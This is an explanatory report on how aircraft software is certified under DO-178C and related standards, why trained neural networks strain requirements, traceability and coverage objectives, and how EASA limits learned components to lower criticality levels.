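# Aviation certification limits on machine learning, and what they imply for frontier AI

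## How aircraft software is approved

Aircraft certification is the process by which a public authority satisfies itself that a design is safe before the aircraft enters service. The more harm a software failure could cause, the more evidence the authority expects from the developer. Machine learning, in which a program takes its behaviour from data instead of written instructions, is hard to fit into this system. Under the European authority's guidance, learned components will at first be accepted only in functions of lower criticality. Aviation admits machine learning only as far as engineers can assure it, which means providing planned evidence that a system does what it must, strong enough for the harm that its failure could cause. This report examines what that limit shows about frontier AI, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time.

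The European limit on neural networks in aircraft comes from guidance and from how regulators handle individual projects; no statute bans the networks. It restricts the role a network may play but not how capable the network may be. Understanding the limit requires knowing the rules for conventional software, which regulators are adapting to machine learning rather than replacing, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*.

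### Authorities and standards bodies

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft designs for the European Union, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does the same for the United States. Each agency examines submissions from applicants, usually manufacturers, and decides whether the designs comply with its rules. A bilateral agreement lets each agency rely on much of the other's work, and this works well as long as both accept the same technical standards.

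Committees of manufacturers, equipment suppliers and staff of the authorities write the main standards for aircraft software and systems. Three organisations run these committees and publish the results. RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, both membership organisations that publish standards for aircraft electronics, share one software standard, which RTCA calls DO-178C and EUROCAE calls ED-12C. At the level above software, SAE International, an engineering society, publishes recommended practices for whole aircraft and their systems: ARP4754, on developing them, and ARP4761, on assessing their safety.

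None of these documents is law. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, three engineers from Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, explains that the FAA accepts DO-178C through an advisory circular and EASA accepts it through its published acceptable means of compliance. The standard goes back to the late 1970s. Its latest revision came with a document on qualifying software tools and three supplements, which Jacklin (2012) summarizes. The supplements cover model-based development, object-oriented programming and formal methods (mathematical proof about programs). "Model" there means an engineer's design model, and none of the three supplements covers software that learns from data.

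### Certificates and means of compliance

The central approval is the type certificate, by which an authority accepts the design of an aircraft, engine or propeller. Every aircraft built to that design can then use the same approval. A company that wants to make a major change to a certified design, such as adding a new camera system to an existing helicopter, can apply for a supplemental type certificate, which covers the change and its effects on the rest of the aircraft. The applicant need not be the original manufacturer, but if the manufacturer will not share its safety data, the applicant may have to recreate the analysis for every part the change affects. Equipment makers can also obtain approval for a device alone, under an FAA technical standard order or its European equivalent, but installing the device still requires separate approval.

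A project starts by fixing its certification basis, the list of requirements that the design has to meet. The applicant then proposes a means of compliance, which is a method, acceptable to the authority, for showing that the design meets a requirement. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* describes this process, which gives applicants more freedom than outsiders tend to expect. The legal rule usually sets a result, and guidance offers one accepted way to reach it, but an applicant may argue for another. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the advisory circular on the main safety rule for the systems of large aeroplanes, opens by stating that it does not have the force of law and describes its methods as acceptable but not the only ones.

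If a design has a novel feature that the airworthiness rules do not cover, the authority can write a special condition, which is an extra requirement for that design. EASA records disputed or novel points, and its position on each, in certification review items. The FAA uses issue papers similarly. These documents let an authority deal with one application before it knows enough to write a general rule. Machine learning has so far entered certification this way. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA handles early applications through special conditions and review items that draw on its published guidance, while the FAA works case by case through issue papers.

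### From hazard to assurance level

How much evidence a piece of software needs depends on a functional hazard assessment, which engineers carry out before anyone writes the software. They list the functions of the aircraft and its systems and work out what would happen if each one failed. Failure includes loss of the function, malfunction and unintended function, and the last two are often worse. Pilots will turn to a backup instrument if the altitude display goes blank, but they may not if it shows a plausible but wrong altitude.

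A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft or the people aboard caused by a failure. Assessors grade each one from no safety effect to catastrophic, taking into account anything that would make it better or worse, such as the weather, the phase of flight, or the crew's chance of noticing in time. They also have to assess combinations, because several conditions that are minor or major on their own can be catastrophic together. According to the FAA circular, failure conditions at the level of the whole aeroplane do not depend on how the designers implement the functions, so a neural network and a hand-written program that do the same job start from the same grade.

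The grade sets a probability target for the failure condition and a development assurance level (DAL), a letter from A to E that determines how rigorously the developer must build the function or item. The Australian military regulator DASA says the level has to be commensurate with the worst credible failure condition. The table gives the probability targets and levels for large aeroplanes, with the number of DO-178C objectives that software at each level must meet.

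| Failure condition | Typical effect | Target for the average probability per flight hour | DAL | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable: 10⁻⁹ or less | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; crew too burdened to rely on; serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote: 10⁻⁷ or less | B | 69 |
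| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in workload; possible injuries | Remote: 10⁻⁵ or less | C | 62 |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; some discomfort | Probable: 10⁻³ or less | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | E | 0 |

According to the FAA circular, the figure of one in a billion comes from the British authority's preparations to certify Concorde in the 1960s. The authority took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of those to the design of aircraft systems, which gave 10⁻⁷ per hour for all such causes together. Analysing every hazard against this shared limit proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per hour. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982, and the values have not changed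 since.

The target is a round number that came out of an allocation, and the FAA does not treat it as a forecast or as a goal for the accident rate. The circular lets a calculated figure miss by a factor of three and still count as "on the order of" 10⁻⁹. Meeting the target is also never enough by itself. No single failure may lead to a catastrophic condition, whatever its calculated probability, and a low calculated probability does not make a condition acceptable if experience shows that it can occur. The target is not excessively strict either. Littlewood and Strigini, two reliability researchers, cite an estimate that a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour still leaves about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

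Engineers use the function's level to assign a level, called an IDAL, to each item of software and hardware that performs the function. ARP4754 allows some items a lower level than their function if the architecture provides independent protection, so that an error in one item alone cannot cause the failure condition. EASA states its criticality limit, the highest level at which it will initially accept a learned component, in terms of IDALs.

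### What DO-178C requires of a developer

DO-178C consists mostly of objectives, which are what a developer must show, and activities, which are suggested ways of showing it. *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle*, a paper from Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, counts 43 of the 71 objectives under verification, which means checking the software rather than writing it.

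Developers start with what the system needs from its software and write high-level requirements. In Wong's interview, *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, Romanski, head of the certification firm Verocel, says these requirements express the software's intended behaviour at its boundaries with the rest of the system. Designers then derive an architecture and low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to write code directly from them. Developers then produce the source code and the executable program that runs on the aircraft.

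At each step the developer keeps trace links in both directions, as Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* stresses. Downward links show that no requirement was lost between the specification and the code. Upward links show that every piece of code exists to meet a requirement, which guards against unintended function. Reviewers compare each product with the one above it, checking that the low-level requirements satisfy the high-level ones and that the code does what the low-level requirements describe.

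Engineers write the test cases from the requirements, never from the code, because a test derived from the code would only confirm that the code does what it does. They test the normal range of inputs and also abnormal conditions, such as out-of-range values and failed sensors. Then they measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code these tests ran. If some code never ran, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

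The measure gets stricter with the level. At level C the tests must execute every statement. At level B they must also make every decision in the program come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, under which the tests must show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program should deploy a device only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has armed it. Two tests, one with both conditions true and one with both false, produce both outcomes and so satisfy level B. But if the programmer typed "or" instead of "and", the faulty program passes both tests. Level A requires further tests in which only one of the conditions is true, and the faulty program fails those.

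Some objectives also require independence, meaning that someone other than the author of an item must verify it. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* lists 33 objectives with independence for level A, 21 for B, 8 for C and 5 for D. Level A has only two more objectives in total than level B, so its extra rigour comes largely from more independent checking. The largest increase in total objectives, from 26 to 62, is between levels D and C. At level D, testing against the high-level requirements is largely enough, while level C also requires the developer to verify the low-level requirements and the code in detail.

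Nearly all of this depends on a person having written a requirement and then written code to meet it, but a training algorithm sets the numbers inside a neural network.

### Why nobody measures the failure rate

An engineer can look up how often a pump or a relay fails, combine the figures for all the parts, and compare the result with the target in the table. Software, however, does not wear out. Its faults are design errors that are present from the start and cause failures only when particular inputs trigger them. There is no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for design errors, as Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C* notes, so the industry turned to assurance of the development process.

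Engineers used to find design errors by testing a system exhaustively, and for a simple device they still can. The FAA circular says that for complex or integrated systems, exhaustive testing may be impossible or impractical. For example, two 32-bit inputs have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations. Trying them all at a million tests a second would take about 585,000 years, without accounting for the order in which inputs arrive. The circular instead recommends development assurance, which consists of planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence that the developer has found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation.

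A regulator might still ask for less than exhaustive testing and settle for a statistical demonstration. Run the software under realistic conditions for a long time, see no failures, and infer that the rate must be low. How long is long enough? If failures arrive at random at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below r, the tester needs a run so long that software failing at rate r would have had at most a 5% chance of getting through it cleanly:

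e^(−rT) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ ln 20 / r ≈ 3/r

The level A target of 10⁻⁹ per hour requires 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years for a single copy. A thousand aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would need a thousand years. The target for a major failure condition, 10⁻⁵, requires 300,000 hours, which is 34 years for one copy but only about four months for a hundred copies running day and night. Statistical testing is therefore practical for targets in the middle of the scale but impractical for the strictest ones. One failure during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7/r hours, where r is the target failure rate. If the developer then repairs the fault, strictly speaking the test has to start again, because the repaired program is a different program.

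The two classic statements of the problem date from 1993. One is *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center. They treated the program as a black box and set a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than the hourly figure above. They calculated that, at this failure rate, a tester should expect to wait over a million years for the first failure with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They added that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies.

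Butler and Finelli then considered shortcuts. The first is to test faster than real time, which helps with slow systems. If a system receives one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, testing needs only 16 days. But a flight control computer receives about ten inputs a second, and the tester cannot change that rate. The second shortcut is to remove bugs one by one, plot the falling failure rate, and extrapolate the curve. Using data from an earlier experiment, Butler and Finelli found that one program would reach the required rate after 23 bugs were removed, and that the last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear. Extrapolation saves very little time because the rarest bugs take longest to find.

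Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with a different argument. A rational observer who starts with no relevant knowledge and sees a program run for t hours without failure should give it a 50% chance of running for another t hours. Such an observer would therefore have to see a billion hours of perfect running to expect a median of a billion hours before the next failure. Prior knowledge could in principle make up for less testing, but nearly all the confidence would have to come from it. Someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to claim a median of a million hours must have practically believed that figure before testing.

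Engineers routinely use redundancy to build very reliable hardware from mediocre parts. The software equivalent is to have several teams write the same program separately and let the versions vote. This improves reliability, but by much less than it would if the versions failed independently, and experiments suggested that they do not. Littlewood and Strigini point out that some inputs are harder than others, so if one team's program fails on an input, the next team's program is more likely than average to fail on it too.

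Their argument also raises a problem for regulators' reliance on development assurance. Suppose a development method has produced n products, all as reliable as required. Starting from ignorance about the method, the expected chance that the next product will also succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, which leaves a one in twelve chance of falling short. By this calculation, a good process is evidence of a good product, but it supports only modest claims, nowhere near one in a billion. DO-178C leaves the case for its own adequacy implicit, so the Explicate '78 project, which NASA Langley carried out under an agreement with the FAA, had to reconstruct it. Confidence in the method rests on engineering judgement and on its record in service.

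DO-178C assigns no failure rate to software at any level. The table above and the one from Rapita Systems list 10⁻⁹ next to level A, but that figure is the target for the system's failure condition, not the rate at which level A software fails. A safety analyst may not assign a failure rate to the software as one would to a relay. The standard offers no guidance on methods that predict software reliability from development data because, as quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, they "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". When Littlewood and Strigini cited the 10⁻⁹ requirement for civil aircraft, they added in brackets that it excluded software faults.

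## Why a trained neural network does not fit the software standard

DO-178C relies on a chain in which people write requirements, turn them into code and check each step. A neural network removes the middle of that chain. Engineers choose the network's architecture, the number and arrangement of its units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum on. A training algorithm adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are close to the right answers. For the networks now under discussion in aviation, engineers then freeze the weights and install the network on the aircraft. Running it on new inputs is called inference.

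The inference program is short and fairly ordinary, and DO-178C can handle it much like any other program. But the network's behaviour depends on weights that no person wrote.

### Requirements

For a camera system that warns pilots of other aircraft, "detect every aircraft in the image" is a plausible high-level requirement. DO-178C then expects low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to write code from. An aircraft seen from the side has wings and a tail, but one approaching head-on may be a few dark pixels, and so may a bird or a speck of dirt on the lens. Engineers can't write the low-level requirements because nobody can list the patterns of pixels that count as an aircraft, which is also the main reason to use a neural network.

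Developers instead supply thousands of labelled images. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that the intended behaviour emerges implicitly from training rather than from "shall" statements. The images therefore serve largely as the requirements. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) wrote explicit requirements for the images for an experimental system that reads airport signs from a camera on the aircraft. The images had to cover three American airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and distances of 10 to 16 metres from the sign. The researchers then tagged every image with the requirements it met. In one set of 552 images, 228 showed fair weather and 48 showed snow. A reviewer can use these counts to confirm that snow is represented, but not to determine whether 48 snowy images are enough or what the network learned from them.

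The same shift appears in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a study by General Electric researchers for the FAA. It considers a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft's nose pointed along the runway after touchdown. The high-level requirement, that the network shall compute the angle between the aircraft's centreline and the runway's, reads like any other. But the example of a low-level requirement concerns the training data, which must include all known, non-adversarial variations in the input that can affect the output. A programmer could not write the network from that requirement, and it does not cover variations the engineers failed to think of.

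### Traceability

The runway network is tiny, with about 2,300 adjustable numbers, called weights, against millions in the networks that find objects in ordinary photographs. It takes a camera image shrunk to 8 by 16 grey pixels, passes it through layers of 16, 8 and 8 units, and produces two numbers, the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline and its heading. Even in a network this small, no single weight stands for "centreline" or "night". Each output depends on nearly all the weights, so a reviewer cannot trace a weight to one particular requirement, because it contributes a little to all of them.

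This breaks the trace links in both directions. Engineers cannot point to where the network implements a given requirement or show that a given weight is there for a legitimate reason. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) considers such tracing practically impossible and concludes that a trained model cannot meet the standard's traceability objectives. The FAA's 2024 roadmap on AI starts from a similar observation, that aviation normally assumes a designer who can readily explain every aspect of the design (*FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, Military & Aerospace Electronics).

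Developers can still trace a network back to the data and the training run that produced it. This helps them find the source of a fault, but it does not show what the weights do.

### Structural coverage

Modified condition/decision coverage, the strictest form of structural coverage, can catch an error such as "or" written in place of "and". The example is the program that should deploy a device only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has armed it. The table gives all four possible tests for the correct program and for the faulty one, which uses "or".

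| Test | Wheels on ground | Armed | Correct program | Faulty program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Deploys | Deploys |
| 2 | Yes | No | Does not deploy | Deploys |
| 3 | No | Yes | Does not deploy | Deploys |
| 4 | No | No | Does not deploy | Does not deploy |

Tests 1 and 4 produce both outcomes, which is enough for level B, and the faulty program passes them. Level A requires evidence that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the arming, and tests 1 and 3 differ only in the wheels, so these three tests meet the criterion for the correct program. The faulty program fails tests 2 and 3.

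Now give the job to the smallest possible network, a single unit. Let g be 1 if the wheels are on the ground and 0 if not, and let a be 1 if the pilot has armed the device and 0 if not. The unit computes

s = g + a − 1

and the device deploys if s is greater than zero, which happens only when both conditions are true. Suppose that training had arrived at 0 instead of −1 for the last number. Then s = g + a, and the device deploys if either condition is true, which is the "or" fault again. But the code now contains only one condition, "s is greater than zero", and the level A criterion is met once the tests have made it true and false. Tests 1 and 4 do that, and the faulty unit passes both. The fault has moved out of the program's logic, which the criterion examines, and into a stored number, which it does not.

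In a larger network, the same few lines of code run once for each unit. A single image usually makes some of the sums positive and others negative, so it exercises every branch of that code. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel cite an experiment in which one randomly chosen input achieved 100% code coverage.

Full code coverage is little evidence of how well a neural network performs, because it would be the same for runway networks with very different errors. Paul and colleagues report the mean squared error, over both outputs, of several networks trained on images from different conditions. The network trained only on morning images had an error of 2.3 on other morning images and 103 on night images. The network trained on all conditions had errors of 3.2 and 15.7.

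For software above level D, DO-178C also requires developers to show that the tests cover the low-level requirements. If those requirements exist only as weights, nobody can list them and check that each one has a test. Researchers have proposed coverage measures for neural networks, but Dmitriev and colleagues judged that new methods of this kind were often at an early stage, with no systematic account of how they would close all the gaps.

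### Unintended function

In conventional software, a function nobody asked for is often a separate piece of code, such as a forgotten test routine, which trace links and structural coverage can expose. A neural network has no such separate piece, because the weights that recognise aircraft also determine the output for a balloon, a lens flare or a screen full of noise. The network produces some output for every input, but training constrains that output only on the training examples and, the developers hope, on similar inputs.

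The examples cover a very small part of the possible inputs. If each of the runway network's 128 pixels could take only 256 shades of grey, there would be about 10³⁰⁸ possible images. The developers trained the all-conditions network on 179,327 images and tested it on 26,396. Nearly all of the possible images are noise that no working camera would produce, but separating the plausible ones from the rest is an unsolved problem. Paul and colleagues put a filter in front of the network to reject abnormal inputs, and they list how to define "abnormal" for such complex inputs as an open question.

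Even a normal runway image may produce a wrong heading if it was not in the training data, and nothing inside the network can reliably flag the error. Paul and colleagues regard this as acceptable behaviour for a network and not necessarily a failure, but in their system it could contribute to a catastrophic failure condition. They therefore class any output that could lead to a failure at a higher level of the system as a failure condition of the network, and they place part of the protection outside the network. Developers of conventional software can treat a wrong output as a defect and look for the line that caused it, whereas developers of a network have to accept some wrong outputs from the start and decide how many the aircraft can tolerate.

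### Deterministic, explainable, robust and correct

Arguments about certifying neural networks often confuse four properties. A system is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output. It is explainable if people can get understandable, reliable information about how it produces its results. It is robust if small disturbances, such as noise or a slight tilt of the camera, do not disrupt its output. It is correct if its output meets the requirements.

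A neural network can be deterministic, explainable and robust to noise without being correct. A detector that answers "no aircraft" to every image is deterministic and easy to explain, and noise never changes its answer, but it is wrong whenever there is an aircraft. Missing an aircraft is still an error even when there is a good explanation for why the network missed it. A network can also be right on every test image and fail when someone slightly tilts or stretches one of them, which Paul and colleagues list as a failure condition for their runway system.

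Determinism causes the most confusion. A frozen network gives the same output every time it gets the same input on the same hardware and software. If a detector reports a 93% probability that an image contains an aircraft, it will report 93% whenever it gets that image again. Kyle Ford of Collins Aerospace made this point at a 2025 industry panel described in *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025), explaining that engineers freeze the model once they have trained and verified it. The charter on the page of EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group writing the new European standard, is therefore misleading about frozen networks when it attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems. However, the aircraft's computer differs from the one used for training, and Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that this can introduce subtle discrepancies unless developers control it rigorously.

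Determinism makes tests repeatable, so an image that the network handled correctly yesterday will come out correctly today. But a tester cannot infer from it how the network will handle an image that nobody has tried. That is true of conventional software as well, and deterministic programs have failed in many ways that nobody predicted. However, a reviewer can read a conventional program and reason about inputs outside the tests, which is almost impossible to do from 2,300 weights, let alone millions. For some networks, mathematical proof can fill part of this gap. The panel's moderator, the former FAA certification specialist Wes Ryan, said that the hard part is proving predictability, not performance. If so, predictability has to include engineers being able to say beforehand what the network will do, which determinism alone does not provide.

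SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides on the draft standard, treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. The same slides describe safety in machine learning in terms of performance thresholds and accepted error. A network that is "correct" in this sense has met its threshold but may still be wrong about the aircraft in front of it.

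### The industry's own gap analysis

In 2019 SAE and EUROCAE set up a joint committee on AI in aviation, known as G-34 at SAE and WG-114 at EUROCAE, with members from industry, the authorities and universities. SAE issued the committee's first report, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (AIR6988/ER-022), on 30 April 2021. According to its abstract, the report reviews existing standards for aerospace software, hardware and systems, assesses whether they are compatible with a typical machine learning project, and outlines what a new standard would need. It concludes, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, that traditional development assurance does not provide adequate confidence on its own. The Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute, an industry research consortium, had raised the same concerns in 2020.

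The committee's slides summarize the gap as three differences between conventional software and machine learning. Conventional engineering starts from human knowledge, written as requirements and models, while machine learning starts from data. A complex trained model is not directly understandable, whereas conventional software is designed for people to read and audit. Unlike conventional source code, the detailed design produced by training does not trace to functional requirements.

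According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee's concerns went beyond DO-178C to gaps in the training data and the difficulty of connecting a component with statistical uncertainty to conventional systems that were not designed for it. The committee also considered the system-level standards, including ARP4754, inadequate. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel disagree about ARP4754. They argue that its objectives do not depend on the technology inside a component, so developers can meet them for a network with standard methods. That seems right about the wording of the objectives. But a system engineer still has to know how often the component will be wrong, and Paul and colleagues list the failure probabilities of networks among the things nobody yet knows how to quantify.

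Both EASA and the FAA have endorsed the committee's concerns. The committee plans to add a standard for learned components between the system and software levels and keep DO-178C for the code. The new standard is still a draft.

### Whether the existing standards can suffice

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel make the best technical case for using today's standards, but only for level D. They assume a network that engineers train with labelled examples before installation and that does not change in service. They move the training out of the software process, so the software team receives a finished network. The team can treat this network as a set of low-level requirements because it consists of simple arithmetic that is precise enough to code from. DO-178C's supplement on model-based development already allows something similar with an engineer's design model. The text from which the developers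 trained the network then counts as the high-level requirements, which people can review and test against in the usual way.

DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements or structural coverage at level D, so the two problems that seemed fatal do not arise there. Dmitriev and colleagues went through the level D objectives one by one and found that a developer could meet all those that apply. They also rejected the option of treating the weights as configuration data, like the tables that adjust a program for different aircraft. The standard would then require the developer to verify all the behaviour that results from the data, which they consider impossible for a large network.

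The FAA has accepted a means of compliance for a small level D network from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes to the pilot. Ford, who worked on it, draws a broader conclusion in Evans's account, saying, "I don't think we need to reinvent assurance." He thinks engineers should verify a function by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whatever technology it uses.

Treating the network as a set of low-level requirements made the argument work at level D, but it makes the argument harder at level C, where the developer has to show that those requirements are accurate, trace to the level above and have tests that cover them. In their 2023 paper on the sign reader, Dmitriev and colleagues examined 23 level C objectives that machine learning affects. They met 14 directly and covered four by testing the model instead of the final code. For the other five, including traceability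 and statement coverage, they relied on the system's design, in which two different networks read each sign and a monitor suppresses the output if the networks disagree about the type of sign or if the locations they give for it in the image are too far apart.

With that design the system can reach level C, even though each network has only been developed to level D. Its safety then depends heavily on how rarely the two networks make the same mistake. To make shared mistakes less likely, the team used different architectures, programming languages, developers and flight simulators for the training images. But Littlewood and Strigini's point that programs written by separate teams can fail on the same difficult inputs probably applies here too, since a sign half hidden by fog is hard for any network. The monitor detects disagreement, so it would miss an error if both networks gave the same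 wrong answer.

FAA-sponsored research raises more doubts about the existing rules. Paul and colleagues, whose report is not FAA policy, write that current standards may not be adequate for systems that use AI. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI. Neither really answers the level D case, which seems sound as a matter of compliance. But that case succeeds because the standard requires little examination of the internal workings of level D software, however it was produced. Requiring so little is reasonable when a failure would be minor, but it does not give engineers a better understanding of the network.

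Ford's principle of judging a function by its behaviour works well at the same low levels. More critical functions also require internal examination, and developers can examine much less in a network than in conventional software. Dmitriev and colleagues describe three versions of their sign reader: one that informs the pilot, at level D; one that can trigger a warning or automatic braking, at level C; and one that guides an aircraft taxiing by itself, at level A or B. They have built the first two and left the third to future work.

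## The limits European guidance puts on learned components

One of Dmitriev and colleagues' three sign readers informs the pilot, one triggers the brakes and one steers the aircraft. They differ in authority, meaning what the system may decide and do without a person, and in criticality, meaning how much harm its failure could cause. EASA grades authority with its AI Levels and criticality with the development assurance level. Its limit on learned components is based on criticality.

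Both scales appear in EASA's concept papers, in which the agency tells applicants, ahead of formal rules, what it expects to ask of AI systems. The most important so far is Issue 02, published in March 2024.

### Who decides and who acts

EASA based its AI Levels on the order in which industry expected to introduce AI: first systems that assist people, then systems that work alongside them, then systems that need little or no supervision. Each level has two parts.

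| AI Level | Who decides | Who acts | What the human does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A: human augmentation | The human | The human | Uses information from the system |
| 1B: cognitive assistance | The human, with the system's help in choosing | The human | Accepts or rejects the system's suggestions |
| 2A: cooperation | The human, or the system under the human's direction | The human or the system | Oversees everything and can override at any time |
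| 2B: collaboration | The human, or the system under the human's direction | The human or the system | The same, while sharing a goal with the system |
| 3A: safeguarded automation | The system | The system | Monitors remotely and can step in |
| 3B: unsupervised automation | The system | The system | Nothing |

At Level 1, a person carries out every action, including those the system recommends. At Level 2, the system can select and carry out actions automatically, while the person keeps full oversight. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the blogger mefby's account of EASA's newest concept paper, explains that at Level 2A the system helps a pilot reach the pilot's own goal, while at Level 2B the pilot and the system work toward a common goal and share information.

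EASA considers accountability at Levels 1 and 2 unchanged from current practice, because the human user remains accountable for the operation. At Level 3 the system has full authority, so someone must first decide who is accountable for the result. Issue 02 leaves Level 3 to later guidance.

A person may be able to override a system without having full control of it. In Issue 01 (December 2021), EASA distinguished two kinds of function. In the first, a person closely monitors the function and can interrupt it at any decision. In the second, a person supervises it only in part and can interrupt it when safety requires, for instance after an alarm. A pilot who has a disconnect button but cannot see what the system is about to do has the second, weaker kind of control.

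EASA's AI Levels classify systems by how much they do without a person, not by how capable or dangerous they are. A small network that adjusts the cabin lighting by itself would be at Level 3B, while a much larger one that suggests radio frequencies to the pilot would be at Level 1B. The lighting can fail without hurting anyone, but an instrument that only displays the altitude can kill everyone aboard if the figure is wrong and the crew believe it. EASA therefore uses a separate scale for danger, and both scales determine which objectives a project has to meet.

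The scheme has since gained a Level 0, which EASA (2026) listed in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. Level 0 covers AI that gathers and analyses information without interacting directly with a user or contributing to a decision.

### The criticality limit

Under Issue 02, EASA will initially accept supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples, only in components that contain no item at IDAL A or B. It will accept unsupervised learning, in which an algorithm looks for patterns in unlabelled data, only at level D. Issue 02 does not yet cover reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

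The same limits apply to the ground systems that controllers use to manage air traffic, but these systems have their own scales. Software assurance levels (SWAL) run from 1 to 4, and the assurance levels (AL) in the ground counterpart of DO-178C run from 1 to 6. On both scales, 1 is the strictest.

| | Aircraft (IDAL) | Ground systems (SWAL) | Ground systems (AL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole scale, strictest first | A to E | 1 to 4 | 1 to 6 |
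| Excluded for supervised learning | A and B | 1 and 2 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Strictest level open to supervised learning | C | 3 | 4 |
| Level open to unsupervised learning | D | 4 | 5 |

EASA's ground limits seem to be a step tighter than its airborne limit. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) cap their draft standard for machine learning at DAL C, AL 3 and SWAL 2, which suggests that the committee treats these three levels as equivalent. EASA's Issue 02 accepts level C in the air but excludes air traffic tools at AL 3 and SWAL 2 on the ground, and EASA does not explain the difference.

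ARP4754 allows independent items to have a lower assurance level than the function they support, but EASA says designers should not apply this reduction to items inside a learned component. The component includes the trained model and the conventional software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. For example, a designer cannot put two level C networks that check each other into one component and present it as level B.

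The scope of this rule is less clear. EASA's wording concerns items within the component. Bezzecchi and colleagues read it more broadly, as barring developers from assuming a lower criticality for a network because it is only one part of a larger system. The difference matters for designs like the sign reader, which reached level C with two networks that each met only level D. EASA's rule forbids this reduction if the two networks belong to one learned component. If they are separate components compared by a conventional monitor, the narrow reading might allow the design, but the broad reading would not.

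EASA calls all of these limits initial and says it will revisit them as it gains experience with the technology.

### Why EASA drew the line below level B

EASA says it excludes the highest levels because there is still little operational experience with its guidance, and because it has no anticipated means of compliance for some of the hardest objectives at those levels. Methods for unsupervised learning are even less mature. EASA's example is the generalisation bound, a quantified limit on how much worse a model may perform on new data than on the data its developers had.

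Both reasons concern evidence. EASA concedes in Issue 02 that current technology may not yet be able to meet some of the objectives it sets, and it presents the limit on criticality as a way to keep aviation safe in the meantime. It does not claim that trained networks fail too often for critical work, or that large networks are more dangerous than small ones.

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the limit slightly differently, as a consensus that machine learning needs more proven reliability before it can carry the highest safety burden. Service experience alone would not remove the limit, though their description suggests it could. It would help with the first of EASA's reasons, but it would not supply the missing methods, and no practical amount of flying could demonstrate the failure rates that level A requires.

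EASA does not explain why the line falls between B and C. One plausible reason is that a failure at level C may injure people, while a failure at level B may kill some of them. Another is the time that testing would take. Suppose that a network's errors lead directly to the failure condition, with nothing else on the aircraft to catch them. A hundred copies running continuously without a failure could demonstrate the target for major failure conditions in about four months. The target for hazardous ones is a hundred times stricter and would take them about 34 years.

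So at level C, a developer who cannot fully analyse a network could in principle rely instead on measuring how it behaves, provided that the test conditions match those in service. At level B this is not practical. EASA does not make this argument, but the argument supports setting the limit roughly where EASA did.

The limit is still blunt, because it treats Paul and colleagues' runway network, which has 2,300 weights, the same as a vision model with millions, although mathematical proof is more likely to work on the smaller network. A finer rule would depend on what developers can prove about each network, but EASA would then have to judge immature methods of proof project by project, for functions where a misjudgement could kill people. The limit lets EASA postpone those judgements until the methods improve.

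EASA reports that some applicants are moving towards knowledge-based AI, also called symbolic AI, because of aviation's safety standards. These systems draw conclusions from explicit facts and logic instead of learning from examples.

### One network in four roles

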